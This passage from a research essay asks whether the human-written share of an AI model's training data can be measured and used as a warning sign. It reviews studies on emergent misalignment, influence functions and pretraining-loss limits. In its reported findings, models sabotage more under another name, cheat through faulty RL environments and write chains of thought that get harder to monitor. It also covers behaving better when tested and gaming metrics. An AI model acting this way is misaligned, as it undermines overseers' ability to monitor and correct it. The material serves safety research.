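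Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also reduced the faults on tests the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is consistent with Lindsey's assessment, because a method that reduces deception on a new test of deception has generalized within one kind of fault, which is less than changing a model's character as a whole.

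Further training can also undo an effect quickly. OpenAI reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though the standard test questions may have missed some remaining misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and harmless answers of the same general kind. These models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. Misaligned answers reappeared when the questions included cues from the subject of the harmful examples, in this case fish and the sea, and became more common as the share of harmful data increased.

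A small dataset can thus have a lasting effect that most tests miss, or a large effect on one test and little effect elsewhere. The dataset's size doesn't reveal either, so anyone who makes a claim about its influence has to specify the situations in which that influence was measured.

### The effect of coming last

Small datasets may have a large effect because developers usually add them at the end of training. Later updates can overwrite earlier ones, but the last updates have no training after them. If so, a million tokens of bad advice would have little effect in the middle of pretraining.

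Tice and colleagues tested this by changing when they inserted the documents about well-behaved AI. In one version, 500 million synthetic tokens appeared only in midtraining, the last 9% of training before post-training. These tokens made up about 1% of that stage, the same proportion as in the version with synthetic text throughout, but only 0.09% of the whole run. They still produced most of the benefit. Before post-training, the late documents had a larger effect than the full set, which included the same midtraining data plus another 5 billion tokens earlier in training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

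In another version, they added the 500 million tokens even later, in a final stage of a billion tokens. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen synthetic text throughout. This is weaker evidence about order because the synthetic documents were also much more concentrated, making up half of the final stage, compared with 1% in the other versions.

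If order explains the effect, a developer should report the human share of tokens at each stage, not just a single total. Readers could then see that a run was, for example, 90% human overall but 5% human in its last billion tokens. Weighting late tokens more heavily in one overall figure would be less useful, because the weights would change whenever training continued. In OpenAI's experiment, training on another 200 examples removed the measured misalignment but would barely have changed the human share of all tokens.

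### The effect of concentration

A small dataset may also be powerful because all of its examples push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal updates in one direction move a model's weights a hundred times as far as a single update. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and move the weights only about ten times as far. Web text contains conflicting advice and opinions about AI, so its effects on any one behavior partly cancel, even though there is far more of it.

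Experiments that dilute the data support this. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers when fine-tuning GPT-4o and found that safety and accuracy dropped dramatically once 10% to 25% of the answers were incorrect. OpenAI also found that emergent misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. Paulo and colleagues' 295 examples were enough, but the model trained on nothing else in that run.

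The planted documents still work as the corpus grows and their share of it shrinks, which seems to contradict this explanation. They probably work because they make up nearly all of the text about the situation they describe. The mixed fine-tuning data in *Conditional misalignment* fits the same pattern, because the harmless examples protected the model on every topic except those close to the harmful examples.

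A token count can account for this by using only the relevant text as the total. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens as text about AI. The 5 billion synthetic tokens added at that stage were 1% of the corpus but about 10% of the text about AI. The true share is probably above 10%, because the filter removed whole documents that may have mentioned AI only in passing. The 10% figure is more informative for questions about how a model behaves as an AI assistant. However, someone has to decide which text is relevant, and two reasonable filters could give quite different shares.

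### Triggering what the model already knows

Order and concentration explain why a small dataset has a strong effect on what it directly teaches, but not why bad career advice changes a model's answers about human relationships. Those answers draw on ideas that the 5,900 examples don't contain, so the model must have learned them earlier. The fine-tuning would then bring out a pattern from the larger corpus.

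The idea agrees with Anthropic's *persona selection model*. It also explains why, in a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, the model did not become misaligned when someone in the training data asked for the insecure code for educational purposes. The code had the same flaws, but a teacher who writes flawed code on request is a different kind of person from a programmer who slips it into someone's project.

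Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, then fine-tuned it on narrow data. The recorded activity helped predict how misaligned the model's answer to that question would be after fine-tuning, so earlier training had already determined part of the outcome. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that outside its trained role, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

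Subliminal learning fits this explanation less well. Lists of numbers don't describe any kind of character, and Tang and colleagues found that students acquired preferences through the teacher's probabilities after less than 3% of pretraining. Some pretraining was still necessary, since students from the earliest checkpoints learned almost nothing from the same teachers. But needing enough training to respond to the signal is a weaker requirement than having already learned the trait.

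If a small dataset works as a trigger, a token count gives roughly the right answer about where the content of the behavior came from, but the wrong answer about what caused it to appear. Suppose people wrote all the pretraining text for the model that learned from bad career advice. More than 99.999% of its training tokens were then human. Pretraining alone produced almost no misaligned answers, and the advice alone would have produced a model that couldn't write, but the two together produced misaligned answers 45% of the time. By the Shapley value, the human share of the misalignment is about 50%. If each stage is credited only with what it added in the order the training happened, the human share is almost zero.

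## Whether influence can be measured well enough to report

No developer could currently publish a trustworthy human share of influence for a frontier model. Researchers can often find individual passages that affected a model's answer, even in a very large dataset. To calculate a human share, they would also have to estimate the size of each effect and follow it through every later stage of training.

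### Influence in large models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of training data, only to models with up to 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a compact approximation of the Hessian. One test examined which training passages most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared little with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing".

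The science fiction result traces a model's behavior to something a person wrote, but it doesn't show how much of the behavior came from people. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text and found that influence was spread over many passages. They also left out fine-tuning.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages (about 160 billion tokens) used to pretrain a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers and ranks the passages by comparing these gradients with the gradient for a fact, such as the country where Carleton College is located. To check the rankings, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top passages. This raised the probability of the right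 answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search.

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. TrackStar's top ten included such a passage for only about half of the facts. Other influential passages gave the model grounds for a guess. For a question about a person's native language, the top passage said the person was born in Amsterdam. A few seemed irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

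Influence is even harder to trace for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions, but almost never the answer to a mathematics problem. The documents that helped with mathematics often showed, in formulas or code, how to solve problems of the same kind.

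Each document usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. A human share for reasoning would therefore be the sum of very many small effects. None of these three studies compared the influence of human-written and model-written text.

A large developer probably has enough compute and storage to score a whole corpus. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining. But a developer who stores compressed gradients, as Chang and colleagues did, can reuse them for other questions. Their index is 87 terabytes. At the same passage length, an index for 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 terabytes.

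*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reduces the computation needed by training a small model to imitate the rankings that gradients produce. The small model is 18 to 35 times faster than the best gradient method in the paper's comparison, but performs much worse on data unlike its training examples. It can also reproduce any mistakes in the original rankings, and those mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation.

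### Removing a known property

A good test of influence functions needs a behavior whose source in the training data is known. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created such cases by removing a property from a corpus and retraining. One property was the correct use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". The test had three steps:

1. **Split the corpus.** A filter separated the sentences with reflexive pronouns from the rest.
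2. **Train two models.** Both started from the same random weights, but one trained on the whole corpus and the other only on the sentences without the property. A test sentence counted only if the first model preferred it to an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself", and the second model did not. The first model had then probably learned the preference from the removed sentences.
3. **Score the training sentences.** For each one, the researchers subtracted its influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct version. If the method works, sentences with the property should rank near the top.

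The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the Hessian and scored about 5 million sentences per test. For the largest training sets, the best results were:

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
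| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, from openly licensed texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | same type | 26% |

On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the others, so the estimates contain real information. But keyword search found the sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, while the best influence method reached 30%. For reflexives and words that need a negative, the influence methods also relied on comparison with an incorrect version of a sentence. Someone studying an ordinary chatbot answer usually has no such version.

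Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Facts can have indirect sources too. The model trained on openly licensed texts had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in its corpus. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still knew more than half of the 113 facts. It may have learned them from related text or from sentences the filter missed.

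*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such indirect sources matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every pattern and with all five sets of starting weights. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

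These results show that influence functions can find text that matters to small models, in this case ones with only 67 million parameters. The test compared influential sentences with random ones, but measuring a human share also requires knowing how large the effects are. A method could rank every sentence correctly and still estimate the total effect of human text at half its true size.

### Failures in fine-tuning

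Influence functions have done worse in fine-tuning experiments with larger models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on a few harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. Llama 2 then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training only on harmless answers, so the harmful examples clearly caused the increase.

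When half the examples were harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful one first in more than 92% of tests on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, the methods ranked a harmful one first in 0.1% to 7.3% of tests, no better than choosing at random. For a request about insider trading, one method gave the most credit to a question about recycling paper. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, picked a harmful example 98% of the time.

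This failure is serious for anyone who wants to measure the human share, because a token count is most misleading when a small amount of data has a large effect. Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a model's weights can change a lot without changing its behavior much. Another possible cause is that at least one of their methods compares raw gradients, which Chang and colleagues found to work far worse than gradients rescaled to the same length. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the newer methods.

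Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to choose fine-tuning examples, then tested the effect of changing them. They measured how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers in those examples had a much larger effect. The models declined more often when the rewritten answers declined the question, and less often when they tried to respond. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

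The influence scores therefore identified useful places to change the data but didn't predict the effect of deleting it, which a measure of the human share must do. Dai and colleagues got clear results from removing the same fraction of the data, 2.5%, perhaps because their models learned grammar from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues started from models that could already decline to answer questions.

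### Errors in a sum over trillions of tokens

Even inaccurate scores could give an accurate total if the errors were random. Suppose the typical error in a document's score is s times the average true influence, and errors in different documents are independent. The total for n documents then has a typical relative error of:

**s / √n**

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 500 tokens per document, contains 20 billion documents. If people wrote half of them, n is 10 billion and its square root is 100,000. Even if s were 1,000, which would make individual scores nearly worthless, the total for the human documents would be off by only about 1%. For the same reason, a large random sample could give a good estimate, so a developer might not need to score every document.

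An error that affects many documents in the same direction doesn't cancel out. Suppose human-written and model-written text have equal influence, but the method detects only half the influence of the model-written text. The measured human share would then be 67% instead of 50%, and scoring more documents wouldn't reduce the error.

Influence scores could understate the effect of paraphrases, because each one gets a score near zero when the others can replace it. Jiao and Xiong found that synthetic examples are more alike than web pages, both in wording and in individual influence. When they trained on sets with up to 50 paraphrases per page, only selection methods that accounted for relationships between examples improved on the baseline. Scores for individual documents therefore seem likely to be less accurate for the synthetic part of a corpus than for the human part.

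The obvious remedy is to score groups of documents together. Jiao and Xiong suggest starting with the groups whose gradients differ most, where individual scores are most likely to mislead. This recovers much of the benefit of scoring every group with a fraction of the computation. But they tested it on a model of 400 million parameters, with groups of several thousand examples. The human text in a frontier model's training data would be one group of perhaps 10 billion documents.

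Ranking documents well also conflicts with adding up their scores. Chang and colleagues rescale all gradients to the same length so that long or unusual passages don't dominate the ranking. With neither rescaling nor their Hessian approximation, one more training step on the top-ranked passages raised the probability of the right answer by 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.95 with rescaling alone. But rescaling discards the size of each passage's effect, which is needed to calculate a total. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, it also appears to have favored very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

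Ruis and colleagues use scores that estimate the size of a document's effect. A score of 1 means that adding the document is predicted to raise the logarithm of an answer's probability by 1. A developer could add these scores up, but would have to assume that the effects of billions of documents don't interact.

A method that works at small scale may not work on a large corpus. When Chang and colleagues tried an earlier method, TRAK, on sets of 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401, where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first. On the full set of 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

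### Data that the model generates as it learns

In RL, unlike training on a fixed corpus, each batch of rollouts changes the model, which then generates the next batch. Removing a single rollout would therefore change the later training data as well as the weights. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, the first study of this problem, warn that ignoring the effect on later data could produce errors that grow exponentially from round to round. They avoid this by measuring influence within a single round, in which the model trains on one fixed batch of its own rollouts.

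Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to follow a sample's influence through later rounds. If Δ is the shift in the model's weights caused by removing the sample, each later update changes it as follows:

**Δ after the update = A × Δ before the update + B × Δ at the start of the round**

A describes how the shift carries over when the model trains on the same data, and B describes how the shift changes the data the model generates. Only A applies in the round that contains the removed sample, because the model has already generated that round's data.

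Measuring influence over a longer period can reverse the result. In a simulated moon landing, some samples seemed harmful when judged only by their immediate effect, but improved the model's performance over several rounds. A human share based on single rounds could therefore count a helpful rollout as harmful.

The longer-range estimates are still poor predictors. On two simulated walking robots, Liu and colleagues removed sets of samples and retrained over two rounds. The correlations between the predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect ranking. TracIn, a simpler method, reached 0.06 and 0.14. Including B made almost no difference, though Liu and colleagues caution that it might matter more in other settings.

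Scores this weak can still help improve training. When the researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, discarding the samples with the worst scores made training more than three times as fast on average. The discarded samples only had to be worse than the rest on average for this to help. Reporting a share requires more accuracy, over far longer runs. The method covers at most five rounds at a time, while Olmo 3.1 Think went through 2,300 RL steps.

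Attribution methods can also get good results in RL just by favoring training steps with large gradients. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used RL to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model a planted behavior with a known cause, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training that taught it. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behavior, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best method aimed at the behavior in two of three runs. Once Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the text was, the scores for individual rollouts changed from run to run, although one signal held in all three.

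*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) described using influence functions to select data for RL on reasoning as an open question. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes the inverse Hessian as impossible to calculate for a large language model, so it uses gradient similarity instead. The choice of target matters too, because the paper's scores depend on a set of validation examples, and noise in that set makes the scores less accurate.

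An estimate of the human share would have to cover pretraining and RL together. If a developer removed a collection of human-written proofs from the pretraining data, the model would write different solutions during RL. If the estimate keeps the original rollouts, the model still learns from solutions it might never have written without the proofs, and the human text gets too little credit. To account for the new rollouts, the developer would have to repeat the RL or predict its outcome. None of these RL studies follows influence from pretraining text into later rollouts.

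### Cheaper substitutes

Retraining a small model without a source of data avoids the approximations in influence functions. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or $10,000 to $20,000 at the prices and chip efficiency used earlier. For less than $80,000, a developer could train one such model on human text, one on synthetic text and one on both. Comparing these with an untrained model would be enough to calculate a Shapley value for any behavior the models show.

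Influence measured in a small model may not be the same in a larger one. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, removing the sentences with words that need a negative lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points for the model trained on 68 million tokens and by 32 points for the one trained on 5.6 billion. Removing those with quantifiers after "there" lowered it by 23 points at 68 million tokens and 10 at 130 million, and had a large effect only with small training sets. Influence can therefore rise or fall with scale. Small models also can't be used to measure how data affects abilities they lack, such as carrying out long software tasks.

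Developers can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning without training a model from scratch by swapping fine-tuning data between pretrained models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of model A on set 1 and another on set 2, then does the same with model B. If both versions of A make a certain error 30% of the time and both versions of B make it 10% of the time, the difference comes from the pretrained models. If the error rate depends on the fine-tuning set, the difference comes from fine-tuning.

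*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies this test to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. The models overwhelmingly kept the biases of their pretrained versions, even after training on different instruction data. This is good evidence that pretraining mattered more than instruction tuning for the differences between those models. The study doesn't cover long RL runs, and it can't separate the influence of human text from that of synthetic text within pretraining. If A and B had both learned a bias from the same web pages, the exchange would show no difference between them, even though the bias came entirely from pretraining.

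Comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage takes the least compute, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the cheating rate rose from 5% before RL to 50% afterward. If each rate came from 1,000 independent attempts, the standard error of the rise would be about 1.7 percentage points. That figure includes random variation in the tests but not in the training, so a second RL run might end with a different rate.

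A pretrained model may fail a test only because it can't follow the instructions, so the comparison is less useful early in training. To find out whether a particular set of human-written tests caused a change during RL, a developer can return to the checkpoint before RL and rerun RL without those tests. For Olmo 3.1 Think, that would take about a seventh as many GPU-hours as repeating pretraining.

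## Which count suits a warning sign

When models learned almost entirely from human text, people came to expect them to reason in readable language, have human-like concepts and values, and not pursue a score at the expense of what their users want. A falling human share could warn that models no longer meet these expectations. A warning sign can be much less accurate than a full account of influence, as long as it moves when the model changes in ways that affect these expectations. The expectations depend on different parts of training, so they call for different counts.

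### What imitation contributes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. A model that learns to expect a certain reply to a question will write that reply when asked. A person, by contrast, can watch a burglar pick a lock without becoming more inclined to pick one. On this view, a pretrained model picks up human habits, including decent ones, without a developer having to define decency as a goal. Byrnes expects systems built mainly by RL to lack these habits and to pursue their rewards ruthlessly, unless someone works out how to design much better rewards.

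In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that data from agents' own interactions with the world will eventually dwarf the human data used today. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated another 100 million through RL. By number of proofs, its human share is about 0.1%. Silver and Sutton welcome the shift away from human data because imitation alone can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They suggest that people could adjust an agent's reward when its behavior causes problems. Byrnes replied in an essay that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved.

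All three therefore expect human text to contribute less to future systems, but they disagree about how dangerous that is. A low human share can show only that one of the original reasons for trusting a model has weakened, so it can't settle the disagreement.

### Readable reasoning

Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki is among those who rely on this method but expect it to become less reliable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Silver and Sutton go further, and believe there are surely more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

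The best count for this expectation is the amount of RL, in rollout tokens or FLOP. A score for the final answer doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the working. If a private shorthand helps the model succeed, RL will reinforce the shorthand. Next-token prediction favors ordinary language instead, whether the training text is human writing or ordinary model-written prose.

The human share of all tokens could raise a false alarm. If a developer replaced half of its human web pages with paraphrases, the human share of pretraining would fall from 100% to 50%, but the model would still be learning from ordinary English. The same count could miss a real change. Rollouts were 0.6% of Olmo 3.1 Think's training tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL would lower the human share by only about five percentage points. GPU-hours would show the increase more clearly, but they would change whenever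 the developer bought faster chips.

Counting RL still isn't enough, because stronger pretraining can also make reasoning harder to monitor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as pretraining loss falls. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. If a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a monitor has nothing to read, even if people wrote all of the model's pretraining text. Developers therefore need to test directly whether reasoning is readable, and do so more often when they add a lot of RL.

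### Human-like concepts and values

According to Anthropic's persona account, an assistant's character comes largely from pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. For anyone who accepts both the persona account and evhub's view, a useful warning sign would show when later training starts to replace the character formed in pretraining.

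The number of unique human tokens is the most useful figure for concepts. A model learns what a lease or a grudge is from text that uses the idea, and reading the same text again adds little. The amount of human text is more informative than its share because a model can still learn from all of the human text when synthetic data is added, which is also why adding synthetic data doesn't cause model collapse. A fall in the amount would be a better reason for concern than a fall in the share, especially if the developer was also dropping rare subjects or languages.

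Values are harder to track by counting text, because small datasets can change them. Training on three million tokens of advice about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4, but the overall token share would not reflect that change. A token count could also raise a false alarm. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, the human share fell by about 1%, but the model behaved much better.

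In principle, influence is the right count for values, but nobody can yet measure it well enough for a frontier model. The best available substitute is to run the same behavioral tests after every stage of training and report the results alongside each stage's human share of tokens. If a model becomes less honest during a stage with almost no human text, the developer knows which data to investigate, but not yet whether the lack of human text caused the change.

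### The pursuit of scores

The amount of RL is a reasonable measure of a model's exposure to Byrnes's main concern, the pursuit of rewards. Pretraining on synthetic text also lowers the human share, but it trains the model to imitate text rather than pursue a score. A warning sign based on the overall token share would therefore flag a model trained entirely on paraphrased encyclopedias, even though such a model is unlikely to pursue rewards.

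However, exposure doesn't determine the effect. Kaplan is concerned about flaws in individual RL environments, and Anthropic has thousands of these. If each produced the same number of rollouts, one faulty environment would account for less than 0.1% of the total. Removing it would hardly change any count of tokens or compute, but might prevent a serious failure. A developer could also double its RL in well-designed environments without making the model any more likely to cheat.

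The change in the rate of cheating between the start and end of RL is a better sign of the effect. This comparison can still miss cheating that a model learned from another model. Suppose a teacher model learns to exploit faulty tests during RL and then writes solutions for a student model to copy. The student might pick up the habit in fine-tuning, when the count of its own RL rollouts is still zero.

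### The dispute over limits on pretraining loss

A recent argument about slowing AI development shows what can happen when people use one number to represent all of training. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

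Loss does not measure the human share, since a developer could lower it with more human text, more synthetic text or a better algorithm. But a loss limit, like a human share calculated only for pretraining, does not cover what happens afterward.

The main advantage of loss is early warning. A developer can measure it before RL begins, and it summarizes broad ability in one figure that doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's internal model from November had reached 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate the recent decline at about 0.156 per year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, and 0.68 after about four months.

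In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list the problems Pachocki describes with the proposal: loss is hard to compare between companies, isn't tied to evaluations that someone could act on, and leaves out advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low loss can go, either.

Davidmanheim explains that comparisons are difficult partly because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 80. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would remove the difference, as long as both companies used the same passage. Several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment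 wouldn't be hard.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses improvements from RL, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It is also easy to manipulate. 机器之心 lists several methods Kaplan discusses that can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from the training text. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it look worse, whereas to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to release a worse product or lie.

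Kaplan also objects that a loss limit would push developers to apply more RL to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. If heavy RL makes models pursue scores, a rule meant to slow dangerous progress could encourage a more dangerous kind of training. The evidence for this is preliminary, and Kaplan's company has a competitive interest in which limits the industry adopts. But the incentive is clear, because RL would be the main way left to improve a model.

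Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, accept much of this criticism but still support the proposal. Their example of manipulation is a capable model that never writes the letter "Z". It gives the letter zero probability, so a single "Z" in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would catch this obvious trick, but might find it harder to decide whether a new tokenizer or training objective was a trick. Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone might be enough to build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models.

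They support the limits anyway because an incomplete limit can slow progress, and developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended, so they would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical and would rather cap the compute available for AI research. Davidmanheim replies that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient".

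The argument for an incomplete limit, that it still restricts pretraining even if RL continues, doesn't apply to an incomplete warning sign. A warning sign that covers only pretraining can make people less cautious, because they may take a steady number to mean that nothing important has changed. The human share of pretraining has this problem as much as loss does.

OpenAI's record shows that the stage of training responsible for progress can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies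 were turning to other methods. Pretraining then sped up again, and since early 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

A measure of pretraining would have missed most of the earlier progress, and a measure of RL alone would have missed much of what followed. Even in 2026, loss was an uncertain guide to the size of the change. According to 机器之心, METR observed that capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much as loss. Mowshowitz adds that the held-out dataset is small. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

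### How a human share could be gamed or drift

Developers have little reason to manipulate a human share that nobody uses, but they would have more if a low share brought extra regulation or bad publicity. The examples below use the stylized run from earlier, with 7 trillion human tokens, 3 trillion synthetic tokens and 1 trillion tokens of rollouts. An asterisk marks cases that start with 10 trillion tokens of rollouts instead.

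| Change | Count affected | Human share before | Human share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the human text once | Seen tokens | 64% | 78% |
| Relabel 2 trillion rephrased tokens as human | Tokens | 64% | 82% |
| Move all synthetic text from pretraining to midtraining | Tokens, pretraining only | 70% | 100% |
| Make RL batches four times as large | Gradient updates | 53%* | 65% |
| Double the efficiency of the chips in RL | GPU-hours | 19%* | 30% |
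| Replace RL with 100 billion tokens of a teacher's solutions | FLOP | 30%* | 69% |

**Repetition** takes a lot of compute to raise the share, since a second pass over the human text would increase the run's total FLOP by about 62%. But repetition is more likely to happen innocently. A developer that runs out of good human pages may repeat them more often, which keeps the human share of seen tokens steady while the model gets less and less new human text. Reporting unique tokens as well would reveal this.

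Relabeling text takes no work and doesn't change the model. A developer could argue that a paraphrase of a human article still counts as human because a person supplied the facts. Under the author rule, the paraphrase is model-written, but authorship can be unclear when a model corrects grammar or shortens sentences. The best protection is to report rephrased text as a separate category, so that readers can apply either rule.

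**Moving data between stages** can change a stage's human share without changing that of the whole run. The table shows this for synthetic text, and the same applies to Kaplan's concern about next-token prediction in RL. If a developer moved a trillion human tokens from pretraining into the RL stage of the stylized run, that stage's FLOP would rise by 75% and its human share would go from zero to 43%. The human share of the whole run would stay at 62% of FLOP. Someone who treated all compute in the RL stage as score-driven would wrongly conclude that score-driven compute had risen by 75%.

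Larger batches and faster chips are routine engineering improvements, but each raises the human share on any count that depends on it. Faster chips are particularly misleading for a warning sign because they make RL cheaper, so the developer may do more of it even as RL's share of GPU-hours falls.

**Learning from a teacher** is also common practice, and any count that covers only the finished model's own training misses the teacher's RL. The teacher in the example might have gone through 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and have a human share of 30% by FLOP. A student that copies its solutions has a human share of 69%, even though it may have learned much of what the teacher gained from RL. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would create the accounting problems discussed earlier, so it is simpler to name the teacher and report its RL separately.

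Web text can make all of these counts drift without any decision by the developer. Suppose a filter once identified nearly all AI-written pages, but newer models write text that it can't recognize. If a tenth of the 7 trillion "human" tokens came from such models, the true human share would be 57% instead of the reported 64%. The developer could test the filter on recent pages of known authorship to detect this, and publish the error rate.

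Measuring influence depends more on choices than on counting. A developer could pick the behavior, the tests and the rule for sharing credit that give the most reassuring result. In the invented example, changing the rule alone moved the human share of cheating from 10% to 100%. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better during it than in use. An evaluator should therefore choose the behaviors and the rule before seeing any results.

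### One headline figure or several by stage

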